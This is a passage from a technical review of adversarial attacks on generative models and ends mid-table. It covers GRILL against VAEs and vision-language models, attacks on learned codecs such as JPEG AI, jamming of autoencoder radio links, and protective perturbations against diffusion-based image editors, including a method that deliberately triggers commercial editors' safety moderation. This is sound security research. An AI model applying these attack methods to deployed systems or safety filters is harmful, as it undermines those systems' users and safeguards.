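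The most surprising result is on the β-VAE, where GRILL had no clear advantage when the model was undefended but gained up to 78% when it was defended, although the model's weights are only mildly ill-conditioned. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that the HMC defence, which corrects the final code, suppresses the older attacks more strongly, while GRILL still receives a useful gradient from earlier layers. That is plausible, but a simpler reason may be that they chose the older attack that did best without HMC, and another might have done better against HMC.

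GRILL gained nothing on the masked autoencoder. The paper attributes this to the model's deterministic codes, which make HMC less effective. HMC needs a probability distribution over codes to guide the correction, and a masked autoencoder does not learn one.

Kuzina and colleagues used smaller images, attacked one image at a time and measured damage differently, so it is hard to say how far these results lower the scores they reported for HMC.

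### How visible the changes are

The paper describes its changes as imperceptible, which is doubtful for the universal attacks on DiffAE. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale for its budgets. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.21 to 0.30 allows each pixel to change by 54 to 77 brightness levels out of 255. If they run from −1 to 1, as is common for diffusion models, the limit is 27 to 38 levels. Changes of that size would usually be visible on a smooth area such as a cheek. For NVAE, the limit is 6 to 13 levels on the first scale and 3 to 6 on the second.

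An earlier version of the paper justifies DiffAE's larger budgets by the higher resolution of its images. But the L∞ norm limits each pixel separately, so it does not grow with the number of pixels. The subtler DiffAE examples use a budget of 0.08 and a change fitted to each image, but the gains of 14% to 16% come from a different experiment.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used a grid search to choose the budgets, balancing damage against visibility. Their example images come from the smaller budgets, where GRILL's advantage is clearest. They acknowledge that the older attacks cause comparable distortions at larger budgets.

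GRILL is a white-box attack, so it is mainly useful for testing one's own model or attacking one with published weights. The experiments cover only autoencoders with continuous codes, not those that choose each part of the code from a fixed list. The attack's source code is public, but no independent group appears to have reproduced the results.

### First tests on models that describe pictures

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also tried GRILL on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures. They asked what each altered picture showed and measured how similar the answer was in meaning to the one for the original picture. On 300 pictures, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma 3's answers more than each of five older attacks did. They give only examples for Qwen 2.5 because a full test would have been too expensive.

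The budgets for Gemma 3 ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the largest is less than a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Saving the altered picture in that format would round away nearly all of the change, so an attacker would have to feed unrounded values directly into the model.

Older attacks can also succeed with larger budgets. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, an ordinary output attack made Gemma 3 describe a photograph of a Bolivian salt flat as Inca terraces in Peru.

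## Image codecs and radio links built from autoencoders

No image standard worked like a shared VAE when Kos and colleagues imagined two people using one to exchange pictures, but JPEG AI now does. The committee behind the ordinary JPEG format began work on it in 2019, and it has become an international standard for compressing images with neural networks. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) covers it in a review of learned codecs, which are programs that use neural networks to compress and restore images.

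### How a learned codec works

Most learned codecs are a kind of VAE. They work in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into a grid of numbers $y$, the latent code.
2. The codec rounds each of these numbers, which gives $\hat{y}$.
3. An entropy coder writes the rounded numbers as bits. A learned probability model predicts each number, and likely values get fewer bits than unlikely ones.
4. The receiver recovers $\hat{y}$ exactly from the bits, and the decoder turns it into a picture.

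A value with probability $p$ costs about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a value with probability ½ costs 1 bit and a value with probability 1/1,000 costs about 10. Training minimises

$$L = R + \lambda D$$

where $R$ is the expected number of bits and $D$ is the distortion, usually the squared pixel error. A larger $\lambda$ gives better pictures and larger files. Engineers state file size in bits per pixel. At 0.5 bits per pixel, a photograph of 768 × 512 pixels takes up about 25 kilobytes, compared with 1.2 megabytes uncompressed.

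### Ruining the picture or inflating the file

Chen and Ma (2021) say in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* that they were the first to attack learned codecs on full-resolution images. Their main attack is untargeted and has a fixed perturbation budget. It maximises $\|C(x') - C(x)\|$, the change in the whole codec's output image when the input $x$ is perturbed to $x'$.

Some researchers assume a white-box attacker because a codec's design and weights are usually public, since senders and receivers everywhere must be able to run it. Other researchers maximise the error in reconstructing the altered image $x'$, $\|C(x') - x'\|$.

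A file-size attack instead maximises the number of bits per pixel, using a small input change that produces code values to which the probability model assigns low probability. The receiver may still get a good picture, but the file takes more storage and bandwidth. *MALICE* (2022) reports that random noise under the same limit as the attack barely changed the file size. It also found ordinary JPEG more robust than learned codecs of similar quality. However, the attack on JPEG used images built on substitute networks, and a more direct attack might have done better.

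Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, noticed that compressed files grew even when the attack was meant only to reduce picture quality. They attribute this to the altered images being noisier and so harder to compress.

### Measuring the damage in decibels

Papers on codecs usually report picture quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is RMSD on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR equals $-20\log_{10}(\text{RMSD})$ decibels. An RMSD of 0.01 is 40 dB and an RMSD of 0.1 is 20 dB. A loss of 6 dB means the error has roughly doubled.

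Kovalev and colleagues score an attack by how much worse the codec reproduces its input:

$$\text{PSNR}(x, C(x)) - \text{PSNR}(x', C(x'))$$

Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, a public toolkit for testing learned codecs, use this score too, but their main score measures how much the codec amplifies the attacker's change:

$$\text{PSNR}(x, x') - \text{PSNR}(C(x), C(x'))$$

For example, if the PSNR is 40 dB between the two inputs and 25 dB between the two outputs, the second score is 15 dB, which means the codec has made the difference between the images about 5.6 times as large. Both papers write their main score as Δ and credit it to Chen and Ma, but their "ΔPSNR" values cannot be compared with each other.

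### Tests of JPEG AI and its rivals

Kovalev and colleagues attacked versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 of JPEG AI and nine other learned codecs with six white-box attacks, using random noise as a baseline. They ran each attack four times with different perturbation budgets, step sizes and numbers of steps, then averaged the results, so each score covers several budgets.

JPEG AI was relatively robust. Version 6.1 did better than 5.1, and the simpler of its two main settings did better than the more complex one, which compresses more efficiently. Attacks that used a loss computed only on brightness still worked against it. CDC, whose decoder is a diffusion model, was the least robust codec. Attacks built for one quality setting of JPEG AI often worked on others, especially from lower to higher bitrates, so an attacker doesn't always need to know the exact setting the sender will use. Some attacks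 also worked across versions.

JPEG AI's good result may be partly due to how it was tested. Kovalev and colleagues computed the attacks on the codec's core network and also tried them on the full codec, which adds filters. An attacker who optimised against the full codec might do more damage. Two of the attacks, including one that Chen and Ma designed for codecs, were ineffective against JPEG AI but worked on another codec. As with DRAW and NVAE, such a gap can come from either a weak attack or a robust model.

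The March 2026 version of NIC-RobustBench covered ten types of codec in 47 variants, with eight attacks and six attack goals. Larger networks tended to be more vulnerable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between network size and the average effect of the attacks. Within each codec family, the variants trained to produce small files were the most robust, perhaps because they blur fine detail and remove some of the attacker's changes with it. These variants also tend to have fewer parameters, so the effect of stronger compression is hard to separate from that of network size.

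The three codecs that use generative models were among the most vulnerable. Bychkov and colleagues think this is because these codecs' codes describe the whole image, so a small change can spread throughout it. Two of the three are also among the larger models, though the third, QRes-VAE, is about the same size as ELIC, a more robust codec.

A codec that is robust to one kind of attack is not necessarily robust to another. The MBT-2018 family held up well against attacks meant to ruin the picture but was the most vulnerable to attacks on file size.

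Bychkov and colleagues found that maximising the reconstruction loss $\|C(x') - x'\|$ damaged picture quality the most, especially when the loss was applied only to brightness. Kovalev and colleagues, however, write that pictures generally came out better under this attack than without it. Their result would be odd, since the attack maximises the same error that their score measures, and they may have misread the sign of the score.

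Lu and colleagues point out that attack budgets and goals vary so much between studies that direct comparison is difficult. As a result, there is no agreed figure for how many decibels JPEG AI loses under an attack of a given size. Bychkov and colleagues show that JPEG AI can also fail without an attack, reconstructing an ordinary, unaltered photograph with severe errors.

### Swapping one picture for another

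The attacks in these two studies degrade the picture or enlarge the file. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (Madden, Dorje and Li, 2025) achieved the targeted swap on learned codecs by altering a source image until its compressed file was bit-for-bit identical to that of an unrelated target image. The receiver therefore sees the target. No one appears to have published such a swap for JPEG AI.

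Madden and colleagues used a latent attack on the codes before rounding. On its own, it mostly failed, either stalling before the files matched or turning the source into a copy of the target. The VAEs in earlier sections compress a digit into a few dozen numbers, but these codecs keep local information about the image. When the researchers edited one patch of the input, the output changed mainly in the corresponding patch.

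They solved this by allowing the attack to change only some of the pixels. The version that worked best altered only every third row, and the untouched rows keep the source recognisable. But the method doesn't limit how much the other pixels may change, and it stops when the files match. An image that people still recognise as the source is enough for a collision, but not for the kitten scenario.

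Madden and colleagues are most concerned about digital signatures. Some systems compress an image and then compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the compressed file. If two different images compress to the same file, they also have the same hash, so a signature for one is valid for the other.

Their countermeasure is to run parts of the codec at lower numerical precision. They discovered it by accident, when a reduced-precision mode on their graphics cards prevented collisions. The codes still came as close together as before, but the files no longer matched exactly. This protects a fingerprint, which changes if a single bit differs, but probably not a person looking at the decoded picture, because a code very close to the target's should still decode to something like the target.

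They also argue that a codec resists collisions better when its Lipschitz constant is large, whereas Barrett and colleagues want a small one for a VAE. But the codec derivation shows only that two colliding images can be more alike when the constant is large, not that they must be, so very different images could still collide.

### Checking the picture before sending it

The sender has the original picture and can run the decoder, so a simple precaution is to decode the file before sending it and compare the result with the original. A ruined or swapped picture would give an unusually large error, as a later section shows. An inflated file is even easier to spot, and the sender could fall back on ordinary JPEG.

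Chen and Ma tested a more elaborate form of this check. The sender makes eight flipped and rotated versions of the picture, runs each through the codec, and keeps the one whose reconstruction is closest to the original. This takes about eight times as much computing. They recommend it along with adversarial training, in which the codec trains on attacked images. Adversarial training also reduced the damage from compressing a picture repeatedly, which can occur without an attacker. After 50 rounds, a standard learned codec had visibly damaged a picture, while ordinary JPEG and the retrained codec had not.

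Bychkov and colleagues tested nine defences that alter the image before compression. DiffPure and DISCO, two neural networks that remove adversarial noise, were among the strongest. But in many cases the undefended codecs gave a better balance of quality and file size, even on attacked images, because the cleaning step can add errors.

They also found that flipping the image before compression and flipping it back afterwards was an effective defense. This is surprising because they describe their attacks as adaptive. Attacking the flipped codec on a photograph is the same as attacking the ordinary codec on the flipped photograph, which should be about as easy as attacking it on the original. They explain that the attacker's changes do not carry over to the flipped image, but that would help only against an attacker who doesn't know about the flip.

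None of these checks helps if the sender is the attacker, as in the signature example. The person relying on the signature would have to compare the decoded file with the image it is supposed to represent.

### Radio links as autoencoders

In an autoencoder radio link, the encoder is the transmitter and the decoder is the receiver. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses links that send 3, 4 or 6 bits at a time. With 4 bits there are 16 possible messages, and the encoder turns each into 7 complex numbers (14 real numbers) that set the transmitted signal. The decoder picks the most likely of the 16 messages.

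The autoencoder in a radio link adds redundancy so that the message survives noise, whereas an image autoencoder removes it. It also outputs a label instead of an image, so the attack is similar to one on a classifier. *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (2019) used the same kind of link and trained it with a standard classification loss.

The attacker transmits a signal $p$ that adds to the message signal $x$ and the noise $n$ on the air:

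$$y = x + n + p$$

Ho and colleagues use a direct code attack. They look for a single signal, used against every message, that maximises the block error rate, which is the share of messages the receiver decodes wrongly. They tested attack power budgets of −2, −6 and −10 dB relative to the transmitter, or 63%, 25% and 10% of the transmitted power.

In the white-box case, the attacker is also synchronised with the transmitter. Ho and colleagues used an evolutionary search and compared it with jamming, which means sending random noise of the same power:

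| Bits per message | Attacker's relative power | Error rate, designed signal | Error rate, jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | about 20% | about 0.9% |
| 3 | 25% | about 0.1% | about 0.001% |

Ho and colleagues picked these examples from their curves, and the rates depend heavily on channel noise. At the highest power, the designed signal also caused roughly two to six times as many errors as two older gradient-based attacks.

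The search overestimated how well the attacks worked. In a test with 4 bits, 25% relative power and a noisy channel, the best signals seemed to cause errors in 68% of messages during the search, but in only 24% when Ho and colleagues tried them with new noise. The 24% includes errors that the noise would have caused without an attack. Estimating each signal's effect from ten noise samples per message instead of one reduced the overestimate but did not produce clearly better attacks.

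Another attack requires knowing the message format and the type of channel but not the receiver's weights. The attacker trains substitute links, finds a signal that works against them and uses it on the real link. Using 10 substitutes instead of 4 generally made the attack stronger, but going from 10 to 14 made much less difference.

All these results come from simulations of very small links with simple noise. Ho and colleagues call the white-box case an upper bound, because timing errors and poor knowledge of the channel would weaken a real attack. Their model also leaves out what happens to the signal on its path from the attacker to the receiver. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this path, with several attackers and moving receivers. Of the 17 earlier studies it compares, only four modelled the attacker's path and none had more than one attacker.

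Jiang and colleagues point out that signals meant for one receiver leak to the others, and that this added interference can reveal the attack. They use a neural network to set each attacker's power and a GAN to make the attacked signals resemble normal ones. In their simulations, this method was more effective and harder to detect than the alternatives they tried. They, too, assume well-informed, synchronised attackers.

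### What the attacker has to control

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs to know | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined picture or inflated file | The picture, before compression | The codec's weights, or those of a similar version | The sender might notice |
| Swapped picture | The picture, before compression | The encoder's weights and a target picture | The picture must still look like the source |
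| Radio errors | The signal on the air | The decoder's weights, or enough to train substitutes, and the timing | Transmission power and the risk of detection |

An attacker can target a codec by altering an image long before anyone compresses it, without access to the connection. An attacker targeting a radio link has to be within range and transmit at the right moment, but doesn't need the sender to use an altered file.

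Decoding before sending doesn't protect against the radio attack, because the interference arrives after the signal has left the transmitter. The receiver has no original for comparison, but it could detect most errors with a checksum, a few extra bits computed from a longer run of messages, and ask for the data again. An attacker who keeps transmitting could still slow the link.

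## Photographs altered so that image-editing models fail

Someone who posts a photograph online may not want strangers to use AI to copy its artistic style or put the person it shows in another scene. The owner can alter the photograph slightly before posting it, so that an editing model returns a ruined picture. This is a Type II attack on the model, with the owner as the attacker. The opponent is an imitator, who runs the model and can first try to remove the alteration, for example by blurring or resizing the photograph.

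### Face editors built from GANs

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, attacked image-translation GANs, whose generator takes a photograph instead of random noise and returns an edited version. StarGAN, for example, changes hair colour, gender or apparent age, and GANimation changes facial expressions. If $G(x,c)$ is the output for photograph $x$ and requested edit $c$, the main attack is

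$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(G(x+\eta,\, c),\; G(x,\, c)\big)$$

This is an untargeted output attack with a fixed perturbation budget. It makes the edited picture as different as possible from the one the imitator would have got without the attack. The attack succeeds if an observer would notice that someone had tampered with the picture, so it doesn't have to hide the subject's identity.

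After looking at examples, Ruiz and colleagues set the threshold for success at an L2 distance of 0.05 between the two outputs. Their "L2" must be the mean squared difference, because some of their L2 values are larger than the matching L1 values, which is impossible for norms. The threshold therefore corresponds to an RMSD of about 0.22, the square root of 0.05. If pixels run from −1 to 1, that is about 11% of the full range, or 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

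A 20-step attack that changed pixel values by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about six of 255 brightness levels, disrupted every output of three GANs: StarGAN, pix2pixHD and CycleGAN. It disrupted only 35% of GANimation's outputs, but doubling the limit raised this to 94%. GANimation replaces only selected parts of the face, so a threshold based on the average change across the whole picture may miss some visible damage.

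Ruiz and colleagues also adapted the latent attack of Kos and colleagues to StarGAN and tried it on 11 of the generator's layers. Attacking the best layer gave an average output distance of 0.82, compared with 1.37 for the output attack.

The owner usually doesn't know which edit the imitator will request. On GANimation, a change optimised for the correct expression succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 46% for one optimised for the wrong expression and 76% for one optimised by cycling through all the expressions. Knowing the correct expression cannot be a disadvantage, so the optimiser probably missed better changes when it used that expression alone.

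Someone can often defeat the protection by blurring the photograph slightly before editing it. When the owner knew the exact blur and included it in the optimisation, about 90% of the protective alterations still worked against StarGAN. When the owner didn't know the blur, cycling through several types and strengths during optimisation also worked much better than leaving blur out.

### PhotoGuard

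Most later work concerns latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which combine a VAE with a denoising network. To edit a photograph, the model uses the VAE's encoder to turn it into a latent code, then adds noise to the code. The denoising network removes the noise in many steps, guided by a text prompt, and the decoder turns the result into a picture. Adding more noise gives the prompt more influence and preserves less of the original. Someone can also fine-tune the model on a few photographs of a person, or a few works by an artist, and then generate new pictures of that person or in that artist's style from prompts alone.

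Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced a protection called PhotoGuard, which comes in two versions. The encoder attack is a targeted latent attack of the kind used on ordinary VAEs, with a cap on the input change:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_t\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $z_t$ can be the code of a plain grey image. The model then edits something close to a grey image instead of the photograph, but it still follows the prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked for a wedding photo based on a protected picture of two men watching tennis, they got two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

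The diffusion attack compares the final picture with a target image $x_t$, which can again be grey:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|f(x+\delta) - x_t\|_2^2$$

Because $f$ is the whole editing process, this attack can also suppress the effect of the prompt, as it did when the wedding suits disappeared. It needs much more computation, because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step. The full calculation did not fit on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps.

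Salman and colleagues compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID runs two sets of images through an image classifier and compares the mean and spread of the resulting features. It is zero when these match, so a higher FID means more effective protection. The FID was 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for the diffusion attack. It was 83 for random noise of the same strength, although the researchers describe those edits as almost identical to ordinary ones. They used only 60 edits, a small sample for FID, so the scores are best compared with 83 rather than zero.

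### Why the encoder is the weak part

Some diffusion models have no VAE and remove noise directly from the pixels. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked models with and without a VAE by making the denoising network's predictions worse, with L∞ budgets of 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures.

| Model | Works on | No attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
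|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The attacks hardly affected the pixel-space models. Xue and Chen attribute this to the lack of an encoder, which in latent-space models can turn a small change in the picture into a large change in the code. A pixel-space denoiser receives the small change directly, mixed with much stronger random noise, and is trained to remove noise.

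The models in the table also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, came closer to isolating it by attacking Stable Diffusion's codes directly, which left the encoder out of the attack. The altered codes decoded to pictures with an odd style. After fine-tuning on these codes, the model reproduced much the same style but did not break down.

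They also attacked the denoising network of a pixel-space model and tracked the resulting change from layer to layer. The change grew in the later part of the network but shrank before the output. They suspect that shortcut connections, which carry information from early layers to late ones, weaken the change's effect.

Xue and Chen used attacks designed for latent diffusion models, so these results don't prove that pixel-space models are safe. A different attack might do more damage.

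### Making the encoder's noise larger

Most protections try to shift the encoder's mean code or mislead the denoising network. Qiu, Li and colleagues argue in *VOID* (2026) that the model tends to remove such changes as if they were noise. At step 700 of 1,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise scale, only about a fifth of the shift in the code remains.

Their method, VOID, increases the encoder's standard deviation $\sigma$ instead, so that the sampled code is mostly random:

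$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i(x+\delta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\varepsilon)\big]$$

The second term reduces the prompt's influence on the output. At each step, the denoising network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the model amplifies the difference, $\Delta\varepsilon$. VOID weakens the prompt's effect by reducing the spread of this difference. The owner doesn't know the imitator's prompt, so uses an automatic caption of the photograph instead. VOID also restricts the change to the half of the pixels where people are least likely to notice it.

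The first term provides nearly all of the protection, with an average FID of 366 when used alone. Adding the second term lowered the FID to 350 but made the protection more effective on models other than the one used to compute it.

Qiu and colleagues found $\sigma$ about eight times as sensitive to input changes as the mean. They report a Lipschitz constant of 0.67 for the mean in Stable Diffusion 1, which would prevent the mean code from changing more than the picture. This is hard to reconcile with evidence cited by Xue and Chen that the code changed up to ten times as much as the picture. The two groups may have used different norms, or the 0.67 may come from a sample of input changes that missed those that change the code most.

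In tests on five datasets of faces, objects and paintings, VOID reached an average FID of 365. Smooth, the best of 24 older protections, reached 113, and random noise reached 14. All were limited to changes of 8 levels. The imitators used strong noise, which favors VOID. At step 700, VOID scored 301 and ACE, another older protection, scored 21. At step 100, where an edit changes much less of the photograph, VOID scored 286 and ACE scored 168.

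The damage was mostly confined to the protected subject. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on protected pictures, FID rose from 24 to 415 for prompts about the subject but stayed at about 20 for unrelated prompts. VOID was weaker on two newer models, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, with FID scores of 105 and 87. These models produced pictures with distorted shapes and wrong colours rather than noise.

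### An imitator who knows about VOID

Qiu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the imitator retrains the whole model, including the VAE. The imitator trains the model to return a protected photograph unchanged when editing it with its own caption. The protected photograph can serve as the training target because it looks almost like the original. In a second version, the imitator also adds a KL term that pulls the inflated $\sigma$ back towards 1.

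On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID was 247 after the first version and 219 after the second, compared with 299 for ordinary editing on the same dataset. The pictures were still badly blurred. Retraining took about two hours and 79 GB of memory, but an imitator who succeeded could share the retrained model.

This is only moderately strong evidence. The imitator's loss stalled for more than 70 steps, which Qiu and colleagues present as a sign of robustness, but as with DRAW, a stalled optimiser may also mean a weak attack. It would take far less computation to skip the random sampling and give the denoising network the mean code, so that the inflated $\sigma$ would have no effect. VOID may also damage the mean, since the encoder computes the mean and $\sigma$ from shared layers, but Qiu and colleagues report no test of this.

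### Cleaning a protected photograph

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested popular tools that artists use to protect their work against style imitation. The tools had been downloaded millions of times in total. Simple, readily available methods, such as upscaling the image, greatly weakened the protection. From a study with human participants, they concluded that imitators could easily bypass every existing tool and that the tools gave artists a false sense of security.

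Because pixel-space models are robust to protective changes, Xue and Chen used one to remove them. Their method, PDM-Pure, shrinks the protected picture, adds a little noise, uses DeepFloyd IF to remove both the noise and the owner's change, and enlarges the result. The imitator needs no information about the protection.

The table shows the FID of edits after other cleaning methods, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. AdvDM protects images by attacking the denoising network's predictions through the encoder.

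| Treatment | AdvDM | PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 166 | 166 |
| Protection, no cleaning | 297 | 375 |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 |
| Cropping and resizing | 210 | 295 |
| Cleaning with a latent diffusion model | 300 | 385 |
| GrIDPure | 200 | 220 |

GrIDPure, which applies a weaker pixel-space model in many short rounds, removed most of the protection's effect. PDM-Pure lowered the score for pictures protected with AdvDM to 161, slightly below the score for unprotected pictures. A latent diffusion model failed to remove the protection, presumably because the protected picture first had to pass through the vulnerable encoder. JPEG compression also removed little of the protection in these tests.

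Qiu and colleagues tested VOID against several cleaning methods, with these FID scores:

| Imitator's countermeasure | Smooth, editing | VOID, editing | ACE, fine-tuning | VOID, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 299 | 220 | 417 |
| Smoothing | 26 | 162 | 73 | 245 |
| JPEG compression | 102 | 201 | 135 | 276 |
| Upscaling | 36 | 168 | 192 | 304 |
| DiffShortcut | 77 | 113 | 88 | 163 |

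DiffShortcut, a method designed to defeat protections against fine-tuning, reduced VOID's scores by more than 60%, but VOID still did better than the older protections.

These results need independent confirmation because some of the scores show patterns that separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce. Qiu and colleagues also tried adding random noise, and for all six combinations of an older protection and an imitation method, the score with noise is exactly 10.00 lower than the score without it. Some scores for different countermeasures are also identical to two decimal places.

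The tests also leave out PDM-Pure and GrIDPure, which clean images in pixel space. Qiu and colleagues did use VOID against two cleaning networks that protect an image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy was about 0.1%, compared with at least 74% under standard attacks. But those networks are built on latent diffusion models, so they have an encoder whose $\sigma$ VOID can inflate. A pixel-space cleaner has no such encoder and would be a more demanding test.

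### Attacking the cleaner

Yang and colleagues assume that the imitator will clean the photograph before fine-tuning a model on it. Their method, AntiPure, therefore attacks the cleaning model. It doesn't try to make a carefully designed change survive the cleaning, because the randomness in the cleaning alters the picture far more than the protection does.

AntiPure adds two goals to the usual attack on the denoising network. One increases fine detail in each small patch of the cleaned picture, because the cleaning process controls fine detail less well than overall structure. The other makes the network's prediction depend less on the current denoising step, so that the network treats strong and weak noise alike. Together they produce a faint grid-like texture, which fine-tuning then amplifies.

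One experiment compared AntiPure with Anti-DreamBooth, an older protection, on photographs of celebrities. The imitator cleaned each photograph with GrIDPure and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. "Identity match" measures how closely the generated faces resemble the real person, according to a face-recognition network, so a lower value is better for the owner. BRISQUE rates the quality of a single picture without a reference image, and a higher score means worse quality.

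| Protection | Cleaning iterations | FID | Identity match | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 10 | 125 | 0.60 | 33 |
| AntiPure | 10 | 54 | 0.64 | 40 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 40 | 77 | 0.64 | 30 |
| AntiPure | 40 | 78 | 0.60 | 48 |

More cleaning weakens Anti-DreamBooth but makes AntiPure more effective. Even so, the identity match falls only from 0.69 to 0.60, and Yang and colleagues accept that their method may not hide who the person is. They hope the flaws will show people that the picture is fake. The comparison lacks unprotected photographs that went through the same cleaning, so some of the loss of quality after 40 iterations may come from the cleaning itself.

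AntiPure requires the cleaner's weights, and Yang and colleagues leave unknown cleaners to future work. An imitator can also save a posted photograph and wait for a better cleaner, and the owner can't change the saved copy.

### Commercial editors

Many people edit pictures through online services whose models are secret. *MIRAGE* (2026) studies OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Nano Banana and xAI's Grok Imagine, and reports that changes designed to work across open models do not protect pictures from such services. It puts the cost of a more direct approach at over $50 per image. Its own approach relies on false moderation, in which the service's safety system wrongly flags the picture as one it should not edit. This protection could stop working when the provider updates its filter.

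Salman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the companies that develop the models, rather than individual users, should provide and support the protection. For example, a company could make sure that its next model still fails on pictures protected against the current one. This would not constrain someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

An owner may also want to allow some edits. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to block sexual edits while leaving harmless ones unaffected. If it works, the model still produces a good picture for most prompts, so a high average FID would be a sign of failure.

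### How much damage is enough

The ranking of two protections can depend on the score used. After ten cleaning iterations, Anti-DreamBooth does better than AntiPure on FID and the identity match but worse on BRISQUE. After 40 iterations, the two are about equal on FID, and AntiPure does better on the other two scores. FID measures how far a set of pictures has moved from a reference set, so a texture that leaves every face recognisable can raise it. BRISQUE responds to such textures but does not measure identity.

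Qiu and colleagues also used CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how well an edited picture matches the imitator's prompt. Smooth and random noise had nearly the same CLIP scores, 27.1 and 27.9, although Smooth seemed far more effective by FID, at 113 against 14. The imitator therefore still got roughly the requested content. VOID lowered the CLIP score to 19.5, which agrees with its high FID.

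Only Hönig and colleagues base their main conclusion on human raters. Qiu and colleagues ran no human study, and Yang and colleagues show example pictures but did not test whether people recognise them as fake. The right test depends on what the owner fears. Visible flaws may be enough to discredit a faked news photograph, but a humiliating picture can hurt someone even if everyone can see it is fake. An artist needs imitations to be unconvincing or unusable. In each case, the person misusing the image can generate many pictures and keep the best one, so a protection with a good average score can still fail.

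## Latent codes that make a generator fail

A GAN has no encoder, so an attacker can change only the latent code. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) searched for codes that make a trained GAN generate images unlike its training data, which they call out-domain examples. With the right code, a GAN trained only on celebrities' faces generated a handwritten digit.

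Their attacker targets a web service that generates pictures from latent codes submitted by users, and wants an offensive picture to appear under the service's name. The service first rejects any code that doesn't look like a random draw from the prior, so the attacker needs a code that passes this test and still produces the offensive picture.

### Finding a code that passes for a random one

The attacker chooses a target image $x_t$ and solves

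$$\min_z \; \Delta(G(z), x_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \,\big(m_i(z) - \mu_i\big)^2, \qquad m_i(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j^{\,i}$$

The first term is the difference between the generator's output and the target. In the second, $m_i(z)$ is the $i$-th moment of the code, which is the average of the $i$-th powers of its $n$ numbers, and $\mu_i$ is the value of that moment under the prior. For a standard normal prior, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The weights $\omega_i$ determine how much each mismatch counts. The search starts from a random code and follows the gradient.

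The second moment determines the norm of the code, because the squared norm is $n$ times $m_2$. Standard normal draws in 512 dimensions have norms near 22.6, nearly all between 20 and 25. A code of norm 60 has a second moment of 3,600/512 ≈ 7 instead of 1, so the service could reject it on its norm alone.

A correct norm isn't enough to pass. A code with 22.6 in one position and zeros elsewhere has a second moment of 1, but its fourth moment is 512 instead of the standard normal's 3. Pasquini and colleagues matched four moments for a normal prior and six for a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

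The service's check was the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the numbers in a code with the prior and gives extra weight to extreme values. Every code passed for the models with a normal prior, and at least 99% passed for those with a uniform prior.

That success rate is slightly suspicious. The test rejects 5% of genuine draws, so about six of 128 genuine codes should fail, and the chance that all 128 pass is about 1 in 700. A service that kept a record of one user's codes might notice that they were too regular, but a test of a single code would not reveal this. The test also ignores the order of the numbers in a code. Rearranging a genuine draw gives exactly the same test result but usually a different picture, which leaves the attacker a lot of freedom.

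### How close the pictures came

Pasquini and colleagues attacked DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, and ACGAN, which also takes a class label. The service chooses this label at random, and the attacker can't change it. The training sets were CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN and ColorMNIST (here, digits on randomly coloured backgrounds). The 128 targets came from four other datasets and included faces, shoes and handwritten characters.

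The table gives the error for models with a normal prior as an RMSD, calculated from the average squared errors they reported.

| Training set | Code size | DCGAN | DCGAN, no moment penalty | ACGAN |
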